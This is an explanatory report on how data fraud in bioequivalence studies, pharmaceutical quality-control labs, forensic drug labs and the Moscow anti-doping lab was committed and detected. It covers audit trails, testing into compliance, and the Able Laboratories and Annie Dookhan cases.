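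How similar genuine profiles are also depends on the drug and the number of blood samples. They will often resemble each other if the drug behaves in much the same way in everyone, or if staff take only a few samples. If the drug produces several peaks at unpredictable times, even one close match is surprising. A single cut-off would therefore be too strict for some drugs and too lenient for others.

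FDA's 20% benchmark comes from experience of measuring the same sample twice, so it indicates what a copied profile would look like. It doesn't show how often two different people's profiles agree that closely. A likelihood ratio requires both figures, and the second is mostly missing. In a description of DABERS that Schütz quotes, FDA acknowledges that current practice has no practical guidelines on how similar two people's profiles can be.

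Fuglsang, Dogra and Sharma (2024), in *Evaluation of Incurred Subject Period Re-analysis (ISPR) as a Tool to Distinguish*, tested a way to fill this gap. Routine checks re-measure selected samples, but under this proposal the laboratory would re-measure some subjects' entire profiles, producing pairs known to come from the same blood. The checker can then compare the similarity scores of these pairs with those of pairs from different people. With suitable scoring methods, the known duplicates were more similar than the other pairs. A suspicious pair that scored like the duplicates would be much harder to explain as coincidence.

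They call this a moderate first step and not a formal test, which would need data from many studies. The laboratory under suspicion would need supervision because it would be producing the reference data. A forger can also dilute a copied sample, lowering the whole curve so it no longer overlaps the original. Schütz suggests looking for profiles that rise and fall together even if their levels differ, but says the thresholds for this are also unresolved. He expects an arms race in which some organisations manipulate data in ways that fool the software.

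### The dispute over comparing groups

A group-by-treatment interaction test is a statistical test of whether the test/reference ratio differs between groups of volunteers. FDA used it against Synapse and found a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference in total-iron AUC between the four groups.

Schütz, Burger and colleagues (2024), in *Group-by-Treatment Interaction Effects in Comparative Bioavailability Studies*, argue that the test is neither useful nor appropriate. They collected 249 well-controlled studies in which volunteers took the drugs in separate groups, typically about six days apart. The test gave a p-value below 0.05 in 15 of 328 sets of AUC data (4.6%) and 18 of 331 sets of Cmax data (5.4%), close to the 5% expected by chance alone. So there was no sign that the groups ever really differed, and nearly all the positive results were probably false.

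The test also detected small differences only 12% of the time in simulated studies with 24 people in each group and true ratios of 0.95 and 1.05. Four FDA statisticians disputed the paper's method and results in a letter to the journal, and the authors published a reply.

These findings are a good reason to ignore p-values of about 0.04, such as the 0.0375 and 0.0376 cited in FDA's letter to Synapse. Those two values add very little evidence, especially since the agency tested several measures. A p-value below 0.0001 is much harder to explain by chance, but its weight also depends on how many studies FDA screened and how common manipulation is.

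The 249 studies even strengthen FDA's reasoning in one respect. If groups of volunteers at the same site almost never have truly different ratios, then a laboratory can't easily explain a large gap as a natural difference between its groups. What remains is luck, manipulation or an honest mistake, such as accidentally reversing the product labels for one group. The test can't distinguish a mistake from manipulation, but a mistake of that kind wouldn't produce pairs of matching profiles. (Companies supplied the 249 studies themselves, so the collection may be cleaner than average.)

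The test's low sensitivity to small differences also matters little when the concern is crude swapping. In later simulations reported in *Group-by-Treatment Interaction Effects in Comparative Bioavailability Studies* (Schütz, 2025), the test detected a difference 91% of the time when the groups' ratios were 0.80 and 1.25. Synchron's ratios were further apart. A forger who made smaller changes would have a better chance of escaping detection.

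Schütz and colleagues also say there is no evidence that manipulation follows the groups in which volunteers took the drug. Someone could look at the first group's results and switch the products for the second only if there was a long gap between the groups, and the gaps at Synapse were four to six days. But a laboratory that analyses the blood in batches after the volunteers have gone home can look at the early batches and tamper with the later ones, however close together the doses were. The ratios are therefore worth checking in the order of analysis as well as by group. Schütz and colleagues object to relying on the interaction test, but they recommend plotting each person's ratio by subject number, which they say would easily reveal a switch.

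Under the international guideline on these studies, completed in July 2024 and since adopted by FDA and EMA, companies must judge bioequivalence from all the volunteers together, without the interaction in the main analysis. They should still examine whether the ratio differs between groups and discuss what that could mean for the data. The final version dropped a request in an earlier draft to look for the root cause of any significant difference, a search Schütz calls futile.

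## Deleted results in pharmaceutical quality-control laboratories

Before a drug maker sells a batch of tablets, its own laboratory has to test them. If a sample fails, an analyst who wants the batch to pass can retest until she gets a passing result and then delete the failures, without copying another profile or inventing a number. The result she reports is a real measurement, so the best evidence is usually in the instrument's audit trail.

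### How a laboratory tests a batch

To find out how much drug the tablets contain, an analyst crushes some of them, weighs out the powder, dissolves it and puts the solution in a vial. The chromatograph injects a tiny amount into a tube packed with fine particles. Each ingredient passes through at its own speed, so each produces a peak at a different time. The analyst also injects a standard, a solution of the drug at a known strength, and compares the area of its peak with the area of the drug's peak in the sample.

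The calculation also uses the weight of the powder. Suppose the analyst should weigh out 200 mg, and 200 mg of full-strength powder would give the same peak as the standard. Then:

strength = 100% × (sample peak area / standard peak area) × (200 mg / weight entered)

If the sample's peak is 90% as large as the standard's and the analyst weighed out 200 mg, the strength is 90%. If she types in 188 mg instead, the computer calculates a strength of 95.7%.

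A single run, or sequence, may contain dozens of injections. It usually starts with several injections of the standard, to check that the instrument gives consistent answers. This is the system suitability test. The software then stores several kinds of file:

| File | What it contains | How an analyst could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The order of the vials, and the weights | Enter a false weight |
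| Raw data | The detector's signal for one injection | Delete it, or abort the run before it finishes |
| Processing method | Rules for where each peak starts and ends | Enlarge the drug's peak, or leave out an impurity |
| Results | The calculated amounts | Report only the last attempt |
| Audit trail | Who ran, changed or deleted what, and when | Switch it off or erase it |

### Out-of-specification results and the Barr judgment

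FDA defines an **out-of-specification result** as one that falls outside the limits set in the drug's application, in official standards or by the manufacturer. Such a result may mean the batch is bad or the laboratory made a mistake, so the laboratory has to investigate.

Retesting can be a proper part of that investigation. But a laboratory that retests until it gets a pass, and counts only the pass, can pass almost any borderline batch. This practice is called **testing into compliance**. In a hypothetical example, a batch truly averages 94 mg per tablet, the minimum is 95 mg, and the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 mg. A single test would pass the batch 16% of the time. The chance of at least one pass rises to 58% with up to five attempts and 82% with up to ten. Anyone who can repeat a test in private, including an AI developer, can raise their chance of a pass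 in the same way.

The rule against retesting until a sample passes comes from *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc* (1993), which the government brought against a generic drug maker in the US District Court for the District of New Jersey. Judge Alfred Wolin accepted that laboratories sometimes need to retest, but not that they could retest indefinitely or ignore a failure without investigating it. *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reports that FDA sent its district offices a summary of the ruling and added the relevant parts to its guide for inspecting laboratories. A consent order also required Barr to tell FDA about every out-of-specification result for the suspended products it brought back.

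BioPharm International called the judge's conclusions "peculiar" and argued that they helped turn a minor problem into a major one. But it also described testing into compliance as the most significant abuse of statistics in this area. Good batches do sometimes fail. In the example above, a batch that truly averaged 96 mg would fail 16% of the time. A laboratory can deal with this by fixing the number of retests in advance and keeping every result.

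### Looking for missing results

In a 1993 guide, FDA told inspectors to compare a laboratory's raw data with the data in the drug's application. Inspectors can now do much of this on the laboratory's computers. They pick a result that passed, then look for everything else the instrument did with the same sample.

An inspector can sometimes detect a deleted result by counting injections. The Chongqing Pharma Research Institute's procedure called for six injections of the standard, but the audit trail showed seven, and someone had permanently deleted the last one. According to FDA's *Chongqing Pharma Research Institute Co., Ltd* (2017), the analyst said it was laboratory practice to make extra injections and delete any undesirable results. Deleting the injections that disagree with the rest can make an unreliable instrument look reliable.

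She can also look for orphans: data files that appear in no report, or log entries whose files are missing. At Zhejiang Hisoar, an FDA investigator compared the file names in a folder with the software's metadata and found that two chromatograms were missing. Some orphans are trial injections, which are unofficial tests run to see how a sample will do before the official one. BioPharm International's *Zhejiang Medicine Receives FDA Warning Letter* describes a firm that kept some results in separate folders and ignored them when it judged the quality of its product. At another firm, analysts could delete injections from a folder called "Test", which had no audit trail. The firm couldn't establish who had made those injections or when they were deleted, according to an FDA letter reproduced by Ofni Systems.

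Analysts may also change the computer's clock. A stability test checks whether a drug is still good after a set time in storage, so the date matters. On 4 March 2016 an analyst at Chongqing Lummy, a Chinese maker of drug ingredients, set an instrument's clock back to 3 August 2015. The analyst made five injections for a 12-month stability test, deleted the first four and reported the fifth as a pass. FDA's inspection began ten days later, and the investigator found all of this in the audit trail. Results for at least five other lots were produced in the same way.

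FDA's *Chongqing Lummy Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2016) also gives the firm's explanation. The quality control manager said the firm had forgotten to do the stability tests, so it created results for the missed dates. That might explain the false date, but not why the analyst needed five injections and deleted four. The firm promised better software and more training, and later recalled the ingredient from its American customers. FDA put the firm on an import alert, which allows the agency to refuse the firm's shipments.

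The inspector also has to check who could log in and what each user could do. At Concord Laboratories in 2006, managers shared a password and analysts didn't need individual ones, according to R&D World, so the log didn't reliably show who had done what. At Jinan Jinda, another Chinese firm, two quality control managers could alter data and switch off audit trails. An analyst had deleted one instrument's logs for a period of more than seven months. The log had survived on a different instrument, and FDA's *Jinan Jinda Pharmaceutical Chemistry Co., Ltd* (2017) describes seven injections of one sample. Someone had deleted the first five and renamed the last two, which the firm reported as passes.

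Finally, she compares the computer's records with notebooks, printouts and rubbish. A slip from a laboratory balance shows that someone weighed something, so a slip in a bin with no matching notebook entry may come from an unreported test. At an Intas plant in India in November 2022, inspectors found plastic bags full of discarded records. Fortune India reports that they included torn test reports and balance slips for finished drugs, and that an analyst had poured acetic acid into a bin containing some of the slips. Another analyst admitted weighing tablets of amitriptyline, an antidepressant, several times and not reporting all the results, according to Healthcare Packaging. FDA sent Intas a warning letter in July 2023 and another in March 2026. The first violation listed in the second letter is a failure to investigate discrepancies and batch failures thoroughly (FDA, 2026).

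### Able Laboratories

Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, is a useful case because its analysts hid failing test results but did not manage to erase them. The company's sales rose from $54 million in 2002 to $103 million in 2004. It had passed several FDA inspections, which McDowall (2025), in *Able Laboratories Fraud Case*, attributes to inspectors reading the paper records, which looked adequate, and not the electronic ones.

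Employees exposed the fraud. PrincetonInfo's *Able Laboratories Turns Toes Up*, which draws on an investigation by the *Star-Ledger* newspaper, reports that a newly hired chemist found tablets that had failed a shelf-life test and took them to the manager of quality assurance. She and three executives who had recently joined the company went to FDA.

Four investigators inspected the company between 2 May and 1 July 2005. Its chromatography software had an audit trail that nobody could switch off. LCGC Europe's *How Able Are You?* (2007) explains that the software also saved a separate result each time an analyst reprocessed a file, so three attempts left three results. The failures were missing from the notebooks but still in the database. FDA (2005) listed examples from 22 batches, including these:

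| Product and test | Original result | Reported result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atenolol (a heart drug): amount dissolved from one tablet | 30.9% | 102.8% | At least 85% |
| Propoxyphene and acetaminophen (painkillers): amount dissolved from one tablet | 72.8% | 98.5% | At least 80% |
| Diphenoxylate and atropine (for diarrhoea): atropine content after 21 months | 78.4% | 90.4% | 80% to 120% |
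| Acetaminophen and codeine: variation in codeine between tablets | 8.3% | 5.5% | 6% |

Analysts and supervisors replaced failing results by changing the processing method, swapping vials, and cutting and pasting the headings on printed chromatograms so that the injections seemed to be in sequence. For one batch, an analyst kept changing the sample weight until the calculated strength rose from 89.9% to 95.9%. Entering a weight about 6% too low would be enough to produce that increase.

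Adjusting a peak's baseline might turn a narrow failure into a pass, but it could hardly raise a result from 30.9% to 102.8%. LCGC Europe makes the same point about the rise from 72.8% to 98.5%. For increases this large, the laboratory probably measured a different solution. According to LCGC Europe, analysts first reinterpreted the existing data, then retested the same sample, and took a new sample if the retest also failed.

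Some of the original results may have been honest laboratory errors. In one batch, a powder sample from the blender contained 238.5% of the intended propoxyphene and 218.9% of the intended acetaminophen. An uneven mixture would normally have too much of one drug and too little of the other, so a mistake in weighing or diluting the sample seems more likely. But Able didn't investigate, so it had no basis for discarding the result. Its rules required the laboratory to write down the number of retests before starting them. They also required a second chemist to do at least 60% of the retests, unless two new chemists did them all. The laboratory had followed neither rule in the case that FDA checked against them.

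Laboratory error is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. Seven of nine batches of slow-release methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders, had initial results that failed or departed from the usual trend. Able rejected two of these batches, but its investigations of them never considered whether the manufacturing process was at fault.

Able's omission of failing results also misled FDA. In March 2004 the company asked for permission to stop testing whether the propoxyphene tablets' ingredients were evenly mixed in the blender. It submitted only passing results, leaving out failures from 12 batches. One was the batch with the 238.5% reading, for which Able reported a propoxyphene range of 94.7% to 105.2%. FDA agreed to the request that September.

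In May 2005 Able announced that an internal review had found "apparent departures" from its laboratory procedures, stopped all shipments, and recalled its whole product line of 3,184 batches. Its shares lost 75% of their value in a day, according to a complaint by the US financial regulator, the SEC (2007). Able later proposed to keep operating under court supervision, but FDA refused to let it restart production. The company filed for bankruptcy in July and sold most of its assets in December.

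The audit trail showed what had happened to the results, and the criminal cases provided evidence of intent. By August 2007, six quality control employees had pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007) reports that their plea agreements described a "secret project", directed from the top of the company, to forge notebook data and win FDA approvals. Shashikant Shah, the vice president responsible for quality, was among those convicted over the scheme. FDA's *Shashikant Shah* (2012) dates the conspiracy to around 1999 and bars him from working for drug applicants for five years. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that he was also sentenced to 18 months in prison.

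### Rules on reviewing audit trails

One of FDA's main criticisms was that Able's quality unit had released batches without reviewing the electronic data or the audit trails. McDowall says this was the first time FDA had cited a firm for not reviewing an audit trail. The American manufacturing regulations require a second person to check that the original laboratory records are accurate and complete. They don't mention audit trails, but FDA now takes this requirement to include the electronic records and their logs.

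Under FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity, if the regulations require someone to review a test result before the firm releases a batch, someone should also review the log of changes to that result (the audit trail) before release. Where the regulations set no timetable, the firm can decide how often to review the audit trail based on risk. In its letter to Jinan Jinda, FDA said that buying new software and switching on its features would not be enough unless the quality unit reviewed the audit trails as part of releasing each batch. FDA also rewrote its pre-approval inspection programme for factories to make a data integrity audit one of the objectives.

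The European Union's rules on computer systems are in Annex 11 of its manufacturing guide. Under the 2011 version, firms should consider, based on a risk assessment, building in a log of changes and deletions (an audit trail), and should review such logs regularly. In July 2025 regulators opened a public consultation on drafts of a new Annex 11 and a new version of the chapter on documentation. McDowall describes the drafts as greatly expanded and more onerous. The draft annex would require firms to keep audit trails switched on and locked so that users can't edit them.

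Twelve years after the Able inspection, such problems were still common among the firms that FDA warned. Rx-360's *Data Governance and Data Integrity Warning Letters 2017* (2018) counted 82 drug warning letters that year, excluding those to pharmacies and similar suppliers that mix their own medicines. Of these, 56 (68%) cited data integrity problems. The percentage can't be applied to all drug makers, because FDA sends warning letters to firms where it has already found serious violations. McDowall thinks many companies, especially larger ones, have fixed their systems, while dishonest ones have moved to subtler methods.

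### What an audit trail can miss

Even an unedited log may not contain the missing result. Some of Chongqing Lummy's software automatically deleted a test's data if an analyst aborted the test. The limited audit trail showed that analysts had routinely aborted tests, but the investigator couldn't tell what the results would have been.

Nobody can read everything in a busy laboratory's logs. A laboratory with 20 instruments that each make 50 injections a day would produce 1,000 chromatograms a day, each with perhaps several log entries. LCGC Europe adds that many audit trails look like gibberish to anyone who doesn't know the software well. Some systems can highlight where a person intervened, so a reviewer can concentrate on deletions, changed weights and peaks redrawn by hand. Able's software could do this, but it helped the inspectors rather than Able's own reviewers.

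Many repeated injections are legitimate. A pump may leak, the power may fail, or the instrument may fail its system suitability test, in which case FDA allows the laboratory to discard the whole run. McDowall describes how dishonest analysts exploit this by stopping a run after one or two injections to see how the results look, or by blaming a fault in the instrument. They can also alter how the software measures the standard's peaks, so that the suitability test fails and they can start again. An inspector can compare the claimed faults with the instrument's repair records. If the data from the aborted runs survive, she can also check whether those runs were heading towards good or bad results, since genuine faults should interrupt both.

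A laboratory may have a good reason to repeat a test but not to delete the earlier result. Beijing Taiyang, a maker of drug ingredients, said its analysts had kept injecting solvent until the baseline was stable, and had deleted the results to save hard drive space. Waiting for a stable baseline is normal practice, but the FDA replied, in a letter quoted by Ofni Systems, that saving disk space didn't justify excluding data and that the firm needed a documented scientific reason.

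As with Synchron's blood samples, the log also can't show what was in a vial, which is why swapping vials worked at Able. And it doesn't record tests that people do, or pretend to do, away from the system. One of Able's batch records from 2001 had the wrong limits for tablet thickness, 0.308 to 0.358 inches, and someone had corrected them by hand. A separate data sheet gave the thickness of 60 tablets as 0.330 to 0.334 inches, in the middle of the wrong range. When leftover tablets from the batch were measured in June 2005, their thickness was within the corrected limits. Most likely, someone had looked at the misprinted limits and made up the 60 readings.

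## Impossible workloads in forensic and environmental laboratories

The 60 thickness readings at Able look like a small case of **dry-labbing**, reporting a laboratory result without doing the analysis. Real tests take time and supplies, so even without an audit trail, a checker can ask whether the analyst had enough of both to do the work she reported.

The best-known example of this kind of workload arithmetic is the case of Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the Hinton drug laboratory in Boston. From 2003 to 2011 she tested substances that police had seized, and prosecutors used her results in court. Two reports by the Massachusetts inspector general contain most of the evidence. Segal submitted both to the state's highest court on behalf of a civil liberties group in *Affidavit of Matthew R. Segal* (2016).

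### How the laboratory tested a drug

Two chemists were supposed to handle each powder. The first weighed it and did quick bench tests. In a colour test, she added a chemical and watched for a colour, such as reddish purple for an opiate. In a microcrystalline test, she mixed a little of the powder with a solution on a glass slide and looked at the shape of the crystals under a microscope. She then wrote down what she thought the drug was and dissolved a few milligrams in a vial.

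The second chemist ran the vial's contents through an instrument that separates the ingredients and breaks each into fragments, then compared the results with those from a known sample of the drug. If the two chemists disagreed, the vial went back to the first. Marijuana was quicker to test because one chemist could identify it with a microscope and a colour test.

The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Hinton Laboratory Drug Lab Internal Inquiry* points out that the instrument stored its data, but the only record of the bench tests was the chemist's own notes. Dookhan could therefore skip that first stage without leaving a gap in any computer file.

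### Samples per day

According to the inspector general, Dookhan analysed 8,391 samples as first chemist in 2004 and 8,777 in 2005. The next most productive chemist averaged 3,640 a year. If both worked 240 eight-hour days a year, Dookhan had about 14 minutes for each sample in 2004, while her colleague had about 32 on average. Dookhan also had other duties, such as helping with quality control.

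Whether fourteen minutes is too short depends on what the samples were. In March 2004 she reported 902, of which 384 were marijuana and 420 were powders. That month had 23 weekdays, or 184 working hours. If a marijuana sample takes at least 5 minutes and a powder at least 30, she would have needed 32 hours for the marijuana and 210 for the powders, a total of 242 hours before starting on the other 98 samples. The 5 and 30 minutes are invented, because the inspector general's reports don't give minimum times. If a powder takes only 20 minutes, the total falls to 172 hours and just about fits.

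The same calculation shows that a colleague who once reported 595 samples in a month could have done the work. Of these, 525 were marijuana, so even if the other 70 were all powders, the testing would have taken about 79 hours. A checker who only counted samples might have suspected this chemist too.

The State Police concluded that Dookhan could not have done all the tests she claimed, according to the Boston Bar Association (2022). That is very likely right, and she later confessed. But showing that her workload was impossible requires a minimum time for each kind of test, which a laboratory can get by timing honest analysts. Without those times, comparing her with her colleagues shows only that her output was extraordinary.

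### Fifty per cent more, or five times as much?

Published figures for how far Dookhan outpaced her colleagues vary widely. JudyAnn Bigby, the state's health secretary, first told lawmakers that Dookhan outpaced them by as much as 50%. CommonWealth Beacon reports that data Bigby's office released later indicated that Dookhan often did four to five times as many tests as the average chemist. Chemjobber (2012), a chemistry blog, quotes a news report that put her 2004 total at 9,239 samples and her peers' average at 2,938.

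Most of the disagreement comes from whom she is compared with. The health department's inquiry also uses the 50% figure, but compares her with the second most productive chemist.

| Period | Compared with | Dookhan's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2011, health department | Second-highest chemist | Up to 1.5 times |
| 2004 and 2005, inspector general | Second-highest chemist | About 2.4 times |
| 2010, inspector general | Second-highest chemist | 1.9 times |
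| 2004, Chemjobber | Average of her peers | 3.1 times |
| Unspecified years, CommonWealth Beacon | Average chemist | Often 4 to 5 times |

The health department says she completed 31.6% of the laboratory's tests in 2010. If nine other chemists shared the rest, they averaged 7.6% each, and she did just over four times as much as that average. She could easily also have done twice as much as the runner-up that year.

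If the inspector general's counts are correct, the 50% figure is too low even as a comparison with the runner-up. The totals also differ between sources. For 2010, the inspector general counted 6,466 samples, including only those for which Dookhan was the first chemist, while *Why Did Annie Dookhan Lie?* (Distillations, 2021) gives 10,933. The higher figure may include samples she confirmed for other chemists, but this is a guess. The 50% figure was the most misleading of these because it made her sound like a hard worker having a good year.

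### Eight years of warnings

Dookhan's numbers stood out from her first full year, but they became much harder to explain after June 2009, when the US Supreme Court ruled that defendants could require the chemists to testify. The case involved drugs tested at the same laboratory. The chemists then spent more time in court and tested fewer samples. Dookhan's output also fell at first, but by December it had risen to 617 samples, her highest monthly total that year. The laboratory's supervisor, Charles Salemi, considered 150 to 350 a month normal. Dookhan marked 87 of the 617 "not tested", which could be legitimate, for example if the case had ended. In 2010 she spent about 200 hours, or 25 working days, on court appearances and still analysed nearly twice as many samples as anyone else.

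Elisabeth O'Brien, who ran the evidence office, raised the December figure with Salemi. In January 2010 they audited a month of Dookhan's paperwork, found some missing entries, and told her to fill in her forms properly. They hadn't looked at the underlying test data, where one of the audited samples should have worried them more. Dookhan had reported cocaine in it, but the instrument found none in the first two runs and then a strong signal in the third.

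Julianne Nassif, the manager above Salemi, gave the health department's inquiry a different account of this audit, saying that the auditors had repeated the tests on selected samples. The inspector general's account is more credible because his office interviewed staff under oath and reviewed the records, and because the Boston Bar Association also found that nobody retested Dookhan's samples.

Annie Dookhan's colleagues investigated her more effectively than her managers did. In the spring of 2011, the chemist Michael Lawler began secretly checking how much testing solution she used and how many microscope slides she threw away. Each crystal test needs a clean slide, so a chemist who reports hundreds of tests should have a bin full of used slides. Hers was nearly empty, according to Distillations. Counting slides is a better check than counting hours, because a chemist who works faster or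 stays late still uses a slide for each test. Lawler took his suspicions to the chemists' union, where an official warned him about defaming a colleague, and he stopped.

Another chemist noticed that Dookhan's preliminary results disagreed with the instrument's results unusually often. But the laboratory kept no log of such disagreements, so nobody could compare her rate with other chemists' rates.

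The managers attributed her speed to extra hours she worked without claiming pay, and Salemi thought she was rushing to please people. The laboratory had a large backlog, so they had little reason to question a chemist who was clearing it. Their explanation was plausible enough to deserve checking, which would have taken little effort. They could have retested a few dozen of her samples or put a senior chemist in her room. Salemi suggested the second option, but Nassif refused. In May 2011 Nassif instead proposed giving her a special project to slow her down.

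Missing paperwork exposed Dookhan in June 2011, when an evidence officer found that she had taken 90 samples without signing them out. Someone then filled in the blank lines in the logbook with the initials of another officer, who was away at the time. Nassif moved Dookhan to writing the laboratory's procedures but let her finish testing the samples she already had. In early 2012 the department told prosecutors that it had no evidence of any effect on the accuracy of her results, though nobody had checked.

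Dookhan resigned in March 2012. The State Police took over the laboratory on 1 July, and on 3 July two staff members asked to speak privately with their new director. Dookhan confessed to detectives that August. By then she had testified about 150 times, according to Distillations, and had never been caught in cross-examination.

### Right answers from tests nobody ran

Dookhan, a chemist, could skip thousands of tests without producing many wrong results because police officers are often right about what drugs they have seized. Distillations explains that police usually submitted a card with their own guess about the drug, and Dookhan copied it. She did test samples that came without a guess, and tested about a fifth of the total.

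The second chemist's instrument should have caught most of the wrong guesses. When its result contradicted Dookhan's, she sometimes added the drug she had named to the vial and sent it back, so the next run matched her guess. Detectives retested the original evidence from several such cases and found her identifications were wrong. In one case she had certified inositol, a white powder sold as a health supplement, as cocaine.

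An invented example shows how rarely skipped tests would be noticed. Suppose an analyst tests 200 of 1,000 samples properly and copies the police guess for the other 800. If the police are right 95% of the time, 40 of the copied results are wrong. Suppose the instrument contradicts all 40, and she corrects half of them and tampers with the rest. Only 20 of the 1,000 certificates are then wrong, although she skipped the bench tests for 800. Someone who retested 50 samples at random would find one wrong result on average, and might well put it down to an honest mistake.

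Looking for patterns in her results wouldn't have helped either. The inspector general found that her share of negative results was in the middle of the range for the laboratory's chemists. Her forged data had realistic statistics because she made informed guesses about real samples.

The inspector general also had samples retested, but not to find out how often Dookhan had guessed right. He picked samples from all the laboratory's chemists that had gone through the instrument more than once, mostly with inconsistent results. An outside laboratory retested 609 of them:

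| Result of the retest | Samples |
|---|---|
| Same drug as the original certificate | 551 |
| Same drug, plus other controlled drugs | 34 |
| No controlled drug | 11 |
| A different substance | 7 |
| Same drug by one method, but not confirmed by a second | 6 |

The retest agreed fully with the certificate in 90% of cases. The rate of agreement for inconsistent samples may have been higher, because his experts had already checked many samples with a handheld scanner and removed 739 that matched. But more than 1,000 were unavailable, in some cases because police had destroyed them or had already had them retested. The figures are reassuring about the laboratory as a whole, but they are very weak evidence about Dookhan's guesses, since many of the samples weren't hers and the selection wasn't random.

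A court that convicts someone on a laboratory certificate relies on the chemist having tested the sample, so a guess is not enough even if it is correct. Dookhan couldn't document which samples she had tested, so all her cases were in doubt. She pleaded guilty to 27 charges in 2013 and received a sentence of three to five years. In 2017 the state's highest court dismissed over 21,000 drug convictions because of her misconduct, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Summary of the Methodology for the Investigation of the Drug Laboratory* (2021).

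### Fast analysts and modest cheats

The digit tests and baseline comparisons used on clinical trials depend on assumptions about what honest results look like, and a forger who knows those assumptions can fabricate data that fit them. A workload check doesn't need such assumptions because it compares the amount of work reported with the time available. Dookhan's results would have passed the statistical tests, but she reported more work than she had time to do.

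This method catches only analysts who report implausibly many tests. If Dookhan tested a fifth of her samples, she did about 1,700 genuine analyses in 2004. She could have reported 3,600 that year, fabricating more than half of them, and her total would have looked normal for a good chemist. An analyst who skips tests to go home early may never stand out in the figures.

Other kinds of misconduct don't raise an analyst's output. Sonja Farak, a chemist at the state's laboratory in Amherst, stole drugs from the samples and took them at work. The same court dismissed another 16,000 convictions in 2018 because of her. She had earlier worked at Hinton, where the inspector general's office examined every chemist's productivity and instrument data and found no evidence that anyone except Dookhan had committed misconduct that affected the tests. That finding offers some reassurance, but productivity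 figures alone couldn't have ruled out theft.

The arithmetic can also make an honest analyst look guilty if she is quick, works unpaid overtime, gets easy samples, or handles many samples together. Dookhan sometimes batched samples, lining up several dozen open, unlabelled vials and preparing them as a group, although chemists were supposed to test one sample at a time. Batching this way saves time. It is bad practice because it risks mixing up or contaminating the samples, but it isn't fabrication. A high count is therefore a good reason to watch the analyst work, count her slides, or retest her samples, but it isn't enough to accuse her of fabrication.

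### Machine time and blind samples in environmental testing

Laboratories that test water and soil for pollution have a similar incentive to cut corners, because clients pay for results by a deadline. In the 1990s, staff at Intertek's environmental laboratory in Richardson, Texas, falsified calibration checks on its instruments. The company later pleaded guilty and agreed to a $9 million fine.

An analyst can fake a calibration with the same peak editing used in drug laboratories, but on the standard instead of the sample. The analyst may then test the clients' samples honestly, but on an instrument whose results shouldn't be relied on. The final report contains only the clients' results, so a checker needs the original calibration files to see the change.

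The inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency has recommended several ways to catch such fraud. One is to look for manual changes to peaks and ask the analyst to justify them. Another is to compare the samples reported with the time the instrument was running. This is workload arithmetic with a machine in place of a person, and it gives a much firmer limit. If each run takes 30 minutes, one instrument can do at most 48 runs a day, and some of those have to be blanks and calibration checks. A laboratory that reports 60 samples from it in a day can't explain the excess by hard work. (The minimum computing time for an AI test could set a similar limit.)

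Altered clocks are another sign. Some pollutants break down or evaporate, so the laboratory has to analyse a sample within a fixed number of days. An analyst who misses the deadline may set the computer's clock back, as one did at Chongqing Lummy. The late run then appears on a day when the instrument was already busy, so a checker can look for overlapping runs or for a file dated earlier than the file before it.

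The most direct check is a **blind test sample**, whose contents the checker knows but the laboratory doesn't. In the weaker version, the analyst knows that the sample is a test. She can take special care with it, run it several times and report the best answer, so the test measures the laboratory's best work rather than its usual work. In the stronger version, called double-blind, the sample looks like ordinary work from an ordinary client.

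To catch a chemist like Dookhan, a test sample would need a wrong label, such as baking powder marked "cocaine", because a chemist who skips the bench tests can get the right answer by copying a correct label. If she skips four-fifths of the tests at random, one mislabeled sample has an 80% chance of exposing her, and three have a 99% chance. This works even if her output is normal, so it can catch cheating that workload calculations miss. The checker would have to look at her preliminary result, before the second chemist's instrument test could correct it. Convincing fakes also take effort to make, and in a police laboratory they require the help of the police.

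### Missing data at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation

A more recent case in Colorado shows that a forensic analyst can skip steps for years without inventing the final result. Yvonne Woods worked for almost three decades as a DNA analyst at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the state's crime laboratory. In 2023 an intern working on a research project noticed that data were missing from one of her old cases. The bureau investigated and concluded that she had deleted and altered data and skipped required steps. It identified problems in about 1,000 cases but did not find that she had fabricated DNA profiles or matches. In January 2025 prosecutors charged her with 102 felonies, including forgery and perjury.

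Colleagues had raised concerns years earlier, as they had at Hinton, but a gap in the data started the investigation. The intern could notice the gap only because the laboratory's DNA instruments, unlike Dookhan's colour tests, were supposed to leave a record at every stage.

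## Two copies of the Moscow anti-doping laboratory's database

Like the crime laboratory in Colorado, the anti-doping laboratory in Moscow kept records of each stage of a test, but someone altered several of those records. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) already had an earlier copy of the laboratory's database, so it could see what had changed. It proved much of its case with deleted data that remained on the laboratory's disks. The fullest account is the Court of Arbitration for Sport's 2020 ruling in *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)*.

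### From urine sample to report

The laboratory tested athletes' urine by chromatography, the method that drug makers use on tablets. Its computers held several linked records:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Raw data file | The instrument's signal for one run |
| PDF | The chart of peaks drawn from the raw data |
| "Found" table | Results of the first test, or screening |
| "Confirmation" table | Results of the second test |
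| "Log_do" table | Who did what in the database, and when |
| Forum table | Messages between staff |

If the screening suggests a banned substance, the laboratory should enter it in the "found" table, run a second test to confirm it, and report a positive result to WADA's online system.

In 2016 Richard McLaren, whom WADA had appointed to investigate, reported that laboratory staff told the sports ministry when an athlete's screening result was suspicious. If the ministry ordered them to "save" the athlete, they skipped the second test and reported the sample as negative. McLaren found that staff also falsified the laboratory's database, but later evidence shows that some of the original screening results stayed in it.

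One such sample is central to *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Union Internationale de Pentathlon Moderne (UIPM)*, a later Court of Arbitration for Sport case about a Russian pentathlete. RUSADA collected the sample at a training camp on 9 August 2014. According to WADA, the instrument produced a raw data file and a PDF, and on 13 August staff entered three steroids in the "found" table. A senior chemist emailed the sample number and the names of the steroids to an official, who replied the same day with the athlete's name and the word "SAVE". The laboratory ran no second test and reported the sample as negative on 14 August.

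### How WADA got the two copies

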